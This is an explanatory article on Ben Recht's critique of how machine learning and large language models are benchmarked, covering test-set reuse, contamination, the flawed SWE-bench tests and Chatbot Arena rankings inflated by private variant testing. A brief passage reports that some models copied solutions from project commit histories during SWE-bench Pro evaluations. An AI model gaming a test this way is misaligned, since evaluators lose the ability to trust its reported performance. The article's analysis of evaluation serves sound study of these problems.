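# Ben Recht's critique of how large language models are evaluated

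## What does Ben Recht say machine learning is built on?

Ben Recht is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a persistent critic of how his own field tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually present a new model with scores from question sets, school and professional exams, and public rankings of rival models. Recht doubts that such scores can establish the worth of a general-purpose system. He doesn't reject scored tests altogether, though. A good part of his writing explains why shared tests have worked so well, and his critique makes little sense without that explanation.

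The longest account is in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), which has a full chapter on datasets and the history of testing on them, a subject that theoretical courses tend to skip. Recht also writes a blog, arg min, and Princeton University Press published his book *The Irrational Decision* in March 2026. The book's distributor, Ingram Academic (2026), describes it as a history of how mathematicians, from the 1940s on, settled on a definition of rationality that turns every decision into a statistical question of risk. Recht gave the shortest version of the argument in *Benchmarking Culture* (March 2026), a summary of a conference talk that he posted on the day the book came out.

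### 1,800 handwritten characters

"Machine learning is prediction from examples, and that's it," Recht writes there. Someone has a collection of things called X and another called Y, and wants a program that predicts Y from X. The programmer builds in as few assumptions as possible and relies on the examples for the rest.

The oldest example in the textbook dates from 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs designed a scanner and used it to record the handwriting of 50 people. Each person wrote the 26 capital letters and the ten digits. The resulting 1,800 characters were stored on punch cards, each as a 12 by 12 grid of black or white cells. Here X is the grid and Y is the letter or digit the writer meant.

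A program that memorised all 1,800 grids would get every one of them right but might still fail on characters from a 51st writer. Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs, therefore built his program with the characters of 40 writers (the training set, 1,440 characters) and scored it on those of the other ten (the test set, or holdout, 360 characters). Hardt and Recht think this may be the first use of such a split. Bledsoe's program got about 60% of the test characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then used the same split and got 41.7% wrong.

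Because Chow kept Bledsoe's split, anyone could compare the two numbers. A shared task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule is a benchmark, and a public ranking of models by their scores on it is a leaderboard. Nobody kept a leaderboard for Highleyman's data at the time, but the error rates that Hardt and Recht collected are enough to draw one up:

| Who | Method | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Munson, Duda and Hart, 1968 | Piecewise linear classifier on 84 edge-detecting features | 31.7% |
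| Chow, 1962 | Recogniser derived from decision theory | 41.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart, 1968 | Nearest neighbour: copy the label of the most similar training character | 47.5% |
| Bledsoe, 1961 | His own n-tuple method, tuned | about 60% |

Random guessing among 36 characters would fail 97% of the time, so even Bledsoe's program had learned something. When Munson, Duda and Hart informally asked people to read the characters, they got 15.7% wrong, which suggests the scans were poor.

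Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far a test error such as 41.7% is likely to be from the true error. It applies if the test characters are independent draws from the same source as the characters the program will be used on later, and nobody looked at them while building it. For *k* models fixed in advance and *n* test cases, all the gaps between test error and true error stay below $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/2n}$ with a probability of at least 95%. With one model and 360 characters, the limit is about 7 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is greater because the characters were written by only ten people and are not independent. With 10,000 test cases, the limit is 1.4 points. Testing a thousand models on the same cases raises it only to 2.3 points, so a whole field can in principle share one test set.

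The guarantee depends on both conditions. Researchers break one whenever they reuse a test set on a model they improved by looking at earlier scores. Recht later helped to measure the effect of this reuse by building new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No theorem can establish the other condition, that future cases come from the same source as the test cases.

### No foundation beyond evaluation

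Recht's argument starts from that second gap. He writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that anybody who has read David Hume knows that formal proof cannot show that a predictor will work on new examples. Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that no reasoning from past cases establishes that future cases will resemble them, because every such argument already assumes the resemblance. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the same assumption. In place of a proof, researchers hold some examples back, score the program on them, and treat a good score as grounds for confidence. Engineers then build on that. The post's central claim is therefore that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation". Recht immediately adds that this statement is descriptive and not normative. He is reporting how researchers convince each other, and leaves open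 whether they should do it this way.

Machine learning has plenty of theory, and Recht's own textbook is full of it. But Hardt and Recht point out that if theory gave usable guarantees about how a model will do on unseen cases, there would hardly be any need for a test set, which supplies an estimate where theory gives none. In a July 2025 post, Recht (2025) goes further, saying that statistically minded researchers have been trying to catch up with practice since 1960 and that when they did give advice, it was usually wrong. The claim about their advice is polemical, and the post offers no systematic evidence for it. It is hard to dispute, though, that the train-and-test routine came out of practice and that researchers adopt a method because of its scores. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the field in nearly the same terms, as research in which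 "anything goes" and only the benchmark moderates it. Because Hardt is Recht's co-author, this is more a restatement than independent support.

*Benchmarking Culture* also explains why evaluation tends to take over everything near it. Recht defines evaluation as measuring the gap between what people said they expected of a system and how it performs. He and Deborah Raji adapted this definition for their 2025 course from Peter Rossi, who had devised it for judging social programmes. The definition doesn't require numbers, but an evaluator who wants to look fair to everyone concerned will want a number, and an evaluator who wants to cover many situations will test on many cases and report the average. Once the average is the declared measure, the obvious next step is to optimise it. Machine learning is a set of techniques for doing that, so it is, in Recht's words, "practically optimal by definition".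 The worry applies well beyond computing, because an institution that agrees to judge its decisions by their average score has more or less decided in advance that a machine should make them.

### Why "Y is not predictable from X" fails as a paper

If evaluation is all there is, only some claims fit the field. Recht describes a successful paper as one that claims Y is predictable from X by Method M and that the reader should be impressed. Critics like to write papers claiming that Y is *not* predictable from X. Recht calls these papers invalid because somebody, a high school student in his telling, will change the rules slightly, make the prediction work, and gloat about it on Twitter.

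Recht loosely calls the negative claim "impossible to refute", but his example, in which someone refutes it, supports the point that nobody can *establish* it. One working method is enough to prove "Some method predicts Y from X", and no number of failures can disprove it, because the next method might succeed. For the same reason, no number of failures can prove "No method predicts Y from X", though one success disproves it. So the critic's claim can be refuted, but the one the field rewards can't. Recht recognizes this. He jokes that the logical positivists, the philosophers who wanted to found science on verifiable statements, would be rolling in their graves, and says that the field advances "by demonstration alone".

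That makes machine learning's broad claims hard to refute, since no present model's failure can disprove a claim that some future model will do a thing. The claim in an actual paper is narrower. It is that a particular method reached a particular error on a particular test set, and anyone with the data and the program can check it. Bledsoe got Highleyman's characters through a dispute over such a claim. Highleyman and Kamentsky had published an analysis saying that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe thought their numbers suspiciously low and asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe's test on that data produced the 60% error. He blamed the size of the dataset and guessed that good performance might take a thousand alphabets, but he had to report the number.

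Negative results can be evidence too, even if they never amount to proof. The best example is in Recht's own textbook, where he and Hardt describe a competition to predict how the lives of children in fragile families would turn out six years after the data entrants were given. Hundreds of researchers submitted thousands of models over five months, and the winner did hardly better than a simple baseline. Hardt and Recht list technical explanations, such as the sample size and missing values, and then say it remains plausible that life trajectories are inherently unpredictable over such a gap. They come close to saying that perhaps "Y is not predictable from X". That suggestion is credible because a great many people tried, under rules fixed beforehand and with every incentive to succeed. Recht's rule applies much better to a lone critic who tried a few methods than to an open competition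 that failed.

Refutations are also hard to publish, so researchers have less reason to check claims even when they can be checked. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked the field's main conferences to create a track for this work.

### From punch cards to protein folding

Highleyman's data had almost no influence. He offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and shipping, and Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty were made. In a Twitter thread that gwern quotes, Recht marvels that Highleyman's dissertation already contained train-test splits, gradient descent and a form of convolutional network, all now standard. He also marvels that Highleyman still judged the project a failure, because the computers of 1959 were inadequate for it. Highleyman had left the subject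 by 1963.

Shared datasets came back in the 1980s for financial as much as scientific reasons. Funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because its results kept falling short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, responded by introducing common speech-recognition datasets and regular scoring. Hardt and Recht quote a later judgement that this made the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof", since sponsors could see for themselves whether scores were improving. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon running their own every hour. MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, followed in 1998 and was in effect the larger dataset that Highleyman's successors had asked for. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. By February 1999, the entries ranged from 12% error for a plain linear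 classifier down to 0.7%.

Competitions with prizes and deadlines came next, and Recht dates them from the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could cut the error of its film-rating predictions by 10%, and a team won the money in 2009. In the ImageNet challenge, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin. Recht says this contest is why the field uses neural networks today, though he jokes about giving a single cause.

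Recht's most striking example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. He says scientists declared the problem solved because AlphaFold did very well in a competition. Entrants in that competition, CASP, predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet made public, so the test set is new each time. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. "Competitive testing on benchmarks can produce Nobel Prizes," Recht writes, and he asks readers to applaud the field for being so honest about how much rivalry drives its members. He does not seem to oppose benchmarks. Hardt concludes more generally in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that anyone who accepts that progress in artificial intelligence is real must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked.

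### Frictionless reproducibility

It is less clear why they worked. Recht's preferred explanation comes from the statistician David Donoho. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argued that some fields had reached "frictionless reproducibility", a state in which researchers can build on each other's work more or less immediately, and that people who talk of an AI singularity misread the past decade. Gelman (2024), in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, lists the three ingredients of frictionless reproducibility as data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges. Bledsoe had to wait for a parcel of punch cards and then write his own program, whereas a student today can download the data and the best existing code in minutes, change one thing, and see whether the score improves.

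Recht replied to Donoho in print with *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, which he has since described as a concurrence and an analysis of "the mechanism and costs". In his July 2025 post, he calls this culture the primary driver of progress in machine learning and compares it to distributed optimisation, in which many processors search for a solution at once and share what they find. He stresses that it deals with uncertainty without elaborate statistics. If the code is public, a doubtful reader can run it and doesn't need significance tests or ninety pages of robustness checks. He also thinks that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and error bars describe only the latter.

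Jessica Hullman, whose call for more statistics in machine learning Recht was answering, makes a fair counterpoint. In remarks that Gelman reprinted, she says it is often hard to tell how much of a score reflects the particular benchmark. Running the code shows only that the score is real. She had just seen results suggesting that models' robustness to deliberately altered inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years while headline scores climbed.

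Recht describes several of the drawbacks in his work. One is that evaluation turns into optimisation. Another is that research becomes dull. Hardt and Recht recall a 1995 conference where Lorenza Saitta attacked a popular repository of datasets for letting researchers publish minor variations on old algorithms that brought small improvements. In 2025 Recht agreed with a commenter who said that machine learning papers had been reduced to advertisements for pull requests, which are code changes that programmers submit to a shared project.

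Recht worries more about secrecy. Frictionless reproducibility needs all three ingredients, but the companies behind the leading language models compete on scores while mostly keeping their data and code to themselves. Recht says that a researcher who probes such a model with clever prompts is studying how people interact with a proprietary product. He thinks even a model with downloadable weights can teach researchers only a limited amount while nobody outside knows what text it was trained on. The one rule he would impose on the field is a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models. A reader commenting under Gelman's post thought this was naive about money, because firms will keep code secret whenever secrecy pays better than sharing. Recht partly agrees. He blames corporate interests at the big conferences for the lack of such a rule and accepts that companies may be about to stop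 publishing, but he sees no reason for researchers to make it easier for them.

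## Do reused test sets and leaked questions make scores meaningless?

A whole field can safely share one test set only if researchers fix their models before they see any scores. Hoeffding's inequality then makes it likely that every model's test error is close to its true error. For 1,000 models and 10,000 test cases, the limit on the gap is the 2.3 percentage points given earlier. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models, a million models would raise it only to 3.0 points.

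In practice, researchers look at the scores, keep what did well and build the next model from it. Test scores can then rise above true performance, because earlier scores on the same test set guided the choice of model. This is called adaptive overfitting, and even random guessing can produce it. If the labels of 10,000 test cases are coin flips, no method can expect to get more than half of new cases right. When a thousand programs guess at random, their scores typically land about half a percentage point above or below 50%. If we then reverse every answer of the programs that scored below half and let all thousand vote on each case, the right answer gets 504 votes on average, with chance moving the count by about 16 either way. The majority is then right on about 60% of the test cases, but it would be right on only 50% of new coin flips. With 10,000 guessers, the test score would be about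 79%.

The vote exceeds the 2.3-point limit by a wide margin because it was built from the scores, and the limit covers only models fixed in advance. To cover models built this way, the guarantee has to allow for every model the scores could have led to. Even if each look at the test set reveals only whether the new model beat the old one, 1,000 looks can lead to any of $2^{1000}$ models, and the limit rises to about 19 points. *The ladder mechanism for ML competitions* describes this exponential growth in the number of possible models as the worst case.

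### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning their models on the same few image benchmarks for nearly a decade, so the scores might have meant very little. Recht and three colleagues checked by building new test sets as similar as possible to the old ones.

For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. They drew on unused pictures from its source, Tiny Images, a much larger collection that groups pictures by keyword. They matched the new pictures to the old ones keyword by keyword, because the most common keyword for "airplane" was "stealth bomber", and a set full of airliners would not have been a comparable test. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates using the original labelling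 instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. The team also removed near-duplicates of the old pictures, and ran no model on the new set of about 2,000 until it was finished. Of the thirty models they then tested, most of the neural networks lost roughly 4 to 10 points of accuracy, and some older methods lost 12 or more.

A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested more models on CIFAR-10 and also built a new test set for ImageNet. The photographs came from Flickr, like the originals, and were uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 candidates for each class and picked the ones that fitted, much as they had for the original. The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on the 10,000 new ImageNet photographs.

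| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, a widely used network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
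| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

If a model is counted as correct when the right label is among its five best guesses, the drop in ImageNet accuracy equals about five years of progress. Sampling error can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 photographs it accounts for about one point either way. The two remaining explanations are that the models had adapted to the old test set or that the new pictures were harder despite the care taken.

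Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to test whether reuse of the old test sets or a shift in the data explained the lower scores on the new ones. If reuse were the cause, it should have hurt the newest models most, because they were developed after the most repeated testing on the old sets. Their scores would have kept rising on the old images but levelled off on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They therefore attribute the lower scores to a shift in the data, not to reuse.

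Counting in points does flatter the best models, though, because they had few errors to begin with. The top CIFAR-10 model went from 1.6% wrong to 4.5%, nearly three times as many, while the errors of the random-features method did not even double. A sceptic could read that as overfitting by the newer models. But the 2019 paper contains a simple piece of mathematics that answers the sceptic fairly well. Give every picture a difficulty, and let the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If a classifier of skill *s* gets a picture of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy over the whole set is

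$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount, with the same spread of difficulty, every classifier's accuracy should fall by the same distance after applying the inverse of Φ. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and random features both fell by 0.45. Recht and his coauthors offer the formula only as an illustration, but it is hard to see why overfitting that grew worse over the years would lower both by the same amount.

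Small changes in how photographs are selected can make a test set harder. From the same pool of ImageNet candidates, the team built three test sets that differed in the share of crowd workers who had picked each photograph. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test set when that share averaged 93%, 3 points lower when it averaged 85%, and 12 points lower when it averaged 73%. The labels were correct in all three. The selection rate can't fully explain the drop, because the original photographs averaged 71% and should have been slightly harder than the 73% set. The team doesn't know what else contributed. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

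An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet therefore applies only to one set of photographs, and choosing them slightly differently can change the score by ten points. The finding that one model beats another is much more likely to hold on a new set.

### Why reuse does so little harm

As the authors admit, the rebuilt test sets couldn't rule out that reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same few points, because comparing models would never reveal it. To rule that out, researchers need a second test set from exactly the same source as the first. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions, has produced many such pairs. Entrants can check their score on a public holdout repeatedly, but the final ranking depends on a private one that the organisers use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), which Recht co-wrote,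 compared the public and private rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Kaggle entrants know that the private scores decide the prize, however, so they have a reason to be careful that an academic who needs the best number in the table lacks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (van Gemert, 2026) tested the effect of deliberately using test scores to choose hyperparameters, the settings, such as the speed of learning, that researchers choose themselves. Textbooks forbid this. The experiments used two image-recognition or toy datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Scores went up, but often by less than other sources of noise. In many cases the forbidden method led to the same model as the proper one, and the rankings stayed essentially the same.

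Recht returned to the puzzle in a 2025 post, "The Adaptivity Paradox". A reading list from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, sums up its question as "Why are we not adaptively overfitting?" His research papers contain several possible answers.

One explanation draws on the Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competitions. It gives entrants a new score only when they clearly beat their previous best, so failed attempts reveal very little about the test set. Researchers who build only on clear improvements may be doing something similar unintentionally. Another explanation is that researchers use only a small selection of the possible models. They train them in much the same way on the same fixed training set, so there may be too few real alternatives for anyone to find one that fits the test set by luck. The 2019 results gave little reason to prefer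 either explanation.

Recht, Hardt and three others argue in another paper, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, that reusing a test set does less harm when the models tested on it are similar. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of 10,000 photographs. If they make their mistakes independently, one will be right and the other wrong on about 3,200 photographs, and luck will typically separate their scores by 0.6 points. If they differ on only 500, luck will separate them by about 0.2 points, so a small lead is stronger evidence of a real difference. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment shared many of their errors. The random guessers in the voting example agreed only by chance, which is why combining their votes could raise the score so much.

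### When the questions are in the training data

All of this assumes that the test cases stayed out of training. Language models learn from text from across the web, where people also post benchmark questions and their solutions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a different problem from adaptive overfitting and potentially a much worse one. A score on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions can reveal at most about 13 bits about the test set, while the answer key contains 10,000 bits. A model that has memorised the key can score 100% and still be useless on new questions.

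*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that questions can also leak during testing, because anyone who tests a company's model through its online service gives the company the questions, which it may store and use to train the next model. The paper also describes how OpenAI reported top results for GPT-4 on a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and said there was no contamination. The programmer Horace He then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

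Recht and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that someone repeat their experiment on language tasks. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI did something close to it with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They wrote a new set in the same style, called GSM1k, and tested models on both. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that the comparison found signs of leakage in several popular models, including Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct. A drop in scores for only some models of similar strength is better evidence that those models had seen the old questions than a drop for all of them, which could again mean only that the new questions are harder.

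A model can also gain an advantage without having seen any of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task* (2024), from Hardt's group, is about developers who train models on material that resembles the test, such as exam-style questions before a multiple-choice exam. This breaks no rule and may even be sensible, but it spoils comparisons because a model with more practice can beat an equally capable one. The paper proposes giving every model the same extra training on relevant material before testing it. It also shows that the sudden jumps known as "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear once models reach a certain size, gradually fade as models train on the test task. Some of those jumps may therefore have reflected familiarity with the kind of test.

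The reassuring findings about reuse apply only partly to language models. If the questions stayed out of training, there is no obvious reason why repeated scoring should do more damage than it did on ImageNet, and van Gemert's results on GLUE suggest the same. But nearly all the image classifiers learned from the same fixed training set, while developers of language models choose their own data and mostly keep it secret. A leak may therefore raise one model's score but not its rival's, which could distort the ranking of models, which held up on ImageNet.

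Recht says little about cheating. *Benchmarking Culture* mentions that Facebook was "caught cheating" on its evaluations but doesn't explain how, and it doesn't discuss contamination. His demand for open training data is more relevant, since outsiders can't search a secret dataset for leaked questions.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark so far to be abandoned partly because of leaked questions. It gives a model a reported problem from a real open-source project and runs automatic tests on the code the model writes. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a checked version of an older benchmark, and developers widely quoted their scores on it. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, citing both contamination and faulty tests in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

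According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some of the tests rejected code that worked. The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the auditors picked problems that o3 had trouble with. Still, 82 is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all those flaws blocked correct answers, an honest programmer could score no more than about 84%. The best models' scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left to tell them apart.

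According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had each memorised some of the original fixes. Memorisation makes the faulty tests worse. If a test expects a detail that the problem description leaves out, a model that has memorised the original fix may pass where a good programmer would fail. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. That suspicion is fair, but OpenAI's own model had also memorised some of the fixes.

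OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Those models found the answers during the test, so this wasn't strictly contamination, and keeping the questions out of their training data would not have prevented it.

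In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) concludes from the episode that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who runs a ranking should publish audit results, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The second score would at least let buyers see whether a model's lead depends on suspect problems. OpenAI is building tests that it will keep private. These should be much harder to leak, but outsiders won't be able to check them for the kinds of faults OpenAI found in the public ones.

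## Do leaderboard wins and exam scores show general ability?

A test without leaks or overfitting can still measure something much narrower than its name suggests. Highleyman's characters tested whether a program could recognise capital letters and digits, and nobody took a low error rate as proof that the program could read. Developers of language models make broader claims. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht describes a move from testing on datasets to "generalist" evaluation, which judges a model as a general-purpose system. He thinks this may be the weirdest change of the past decade.

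### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Recht traces the change through three OpenAI papers. He says the first, from 2019, declared GPT-2 a general-purpose predictor but supported this with fairly standard tests. That is accurate. OpenAI tested GPT-2, without further training, on datasets that other researchers had built, and it set records on seven of the eight datasets that measure how well a model predicts text.

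Recht says that with GPT-3, OpenAI moved to evaluations that were harder to pin down, in "natural language inference", though the paper still had tables of scores. The example is badly chosen because natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is a conventional task with fixed datasets, and GPT-3 did rather poorly on it. The 2020 paper contains better examples. OpenAI gave the model analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and compared its score with the average applicant's. It also asked people to tell the model's short news articles from human ones, and they were right only about 52% of the time.

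Recht writes that for GPT-4 "we didn't even get a paper", only a press release, formatted like a paper, that bragged about standardised tests. The 2023 report did emphasise exams, especially a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, and it withheld the model's size and training data. But it also included a table of ordinary benchmarks, which Recht doesn't mention, so OpenAI added exams to the older tests rather than replacing them.

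Recht doesn't dispute GPT-4's exam results. He concedes that the model surpassed expectations, so it did very well if evaluation measures the gap between expectations and performance. He mocks the press coverage that then announced the end of education and white-collar work.

### What an exam score assumes

Predicting the end of white-collar work from a bar exam score requires two inferences. The first is that a model that answered these questions well should do well on other bar exam questions. This is the ordinary inference from a test set, and it is sound if the test questions didn't leak into the training data. The second is that the model can also do the rest of a lawyer's work, such as interviewing a client or noticing what a contract leaves out, which the exam doesn't test.

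The exam is still informative about people, because someone who can answer such questions from memory has usually studied law for years and picked up other skills along the way. The same inference can fail for machines. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at mathematics, but a pocket calculator can do it without any broader mathematical ability. A language model may have been trained on more legal text than any lawyer has read, without ever having worked with a client, so evaluators have to check whether its exam scores go with the other skills. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure is called its construct validity, and a test can have it for people but lack it for models.

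Raji, Bender and colleagues made this objection in full in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), sixteen months before GPT-4. Deborah Raji later taught the evaluation course with Recht. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but has a room just for carrots and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" are like this museum, because they claim to cover everything but were put together from whatever was at hand.

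Raji and colleagues examine two benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. GLUE's creators reasoned that a person who knows a language can use it for any task in that language, so a good test should check whether a system can carry what it learned from one task to another. This reasoning again starts from how people work. Raji and colleagues point out that shared tasks began with narrow, practical goals such as speech recognition, where they protected funders from being dazzled. Calling a benchmark "general" weakens that protection. Raji and colleagues don't deny that such benchmarks are useful.

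Taken strictly, the museum argument would rule out broad conclusions from any test, even a driving test, because every test is finite. But a finite test can support a broad claim if its questions are a fair sample from a defined range. The more damaging criticism is that nobody defined the range. The paper cites Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany.

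Developers still pick their tests this way. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. That figure overstates how much developers' choices differ, because the sample includes models that make images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and because a benchmark used once counts as much as one used forty times. Even so, the most popular benchmark, the school mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed.

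More worryingly, model announcements label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". About three quarters of releases cited at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but some of these tests lean heavily on a few subjects. GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, and Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics. Two of the other tests were meant to track progress towards an AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, but it is unclear which adults and which tasks.

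Criticism of a test seems to have little effect on whether developers cite it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found in developers' announcements came after that report. Their study covers only announcements, and developers report more tests in their technical documents.

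Developers are now dropping some of the older exams from those reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it. These developers prefer harder tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The harder tests are better at distinguishing among the best models, but inferring how well a model does other work from a high score still requires the same assumption.

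### Llama 4 and the best of 27

User votes look like a way around the problem, since users bring their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula much like the one used for chess players. A model rated *R* should beat one rated *S* with probability

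$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(S-R)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Labels can change which text people prefer. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (March 2026), Recht describes an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, who asked 186 people to compare a published translation of Raymond Queneau's exercises in literary style with AI versions. People chose the AI version 55% of the time without labels and 48% with them. When the researchers swapped the labels, people chose the text they believed to be human 62% of the time. The Arena avoids that bias by keeping answers anonymous, but a vote still records only which answer someone liked.

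Meta showed how a company can exploit this. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on the Arena. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. Meta disclosed this in the announcement but did not release that version. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

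If this is what Recht means, his remark that Facebook was "caught cheating" is a harsh but defensible summary. He also says the company "nuked" its AI division after it did badly on "GPT4-style evaluation". Meta did reorganise its AI work in 2025, and paid about $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive joined Meta to lead that work. But the trouble was over disappointed users and a ranking based on votes, and had little to do with standardised exams.

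Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that the Arena had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 variants in one month before the Llama 4 release.

Picking the best of 27 variants inflates the winner's score even if all 27 are equally good, because each measured rating is the true rating plus some noise. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true rating, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is $1 - 0.977^{27}$, or about 46%. On average, the best of 27 equally good variants scores about two standard deviations above its true rating.

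The effect in points depends on the number of votes. For a model in evenly matched contests against opponents of known strength, with no ties, the standard deviation of its rating is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after *n* votes. With 3,000 votes per variant, the winner's rating would be about 13 points too high, which corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52% against an equally strong model. With 300 votes per variant, it would be 40 points too high.

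Fresh votes after release would gradually correct this error, as long as users were voting on the same model. But they wouldn't correct the ranking if the winning variant were truly better at pleasing Arena voters and no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data and found that the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (ones anybody can download) shared 29.7%. They disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena and suspected that the site was showing them too seldom.

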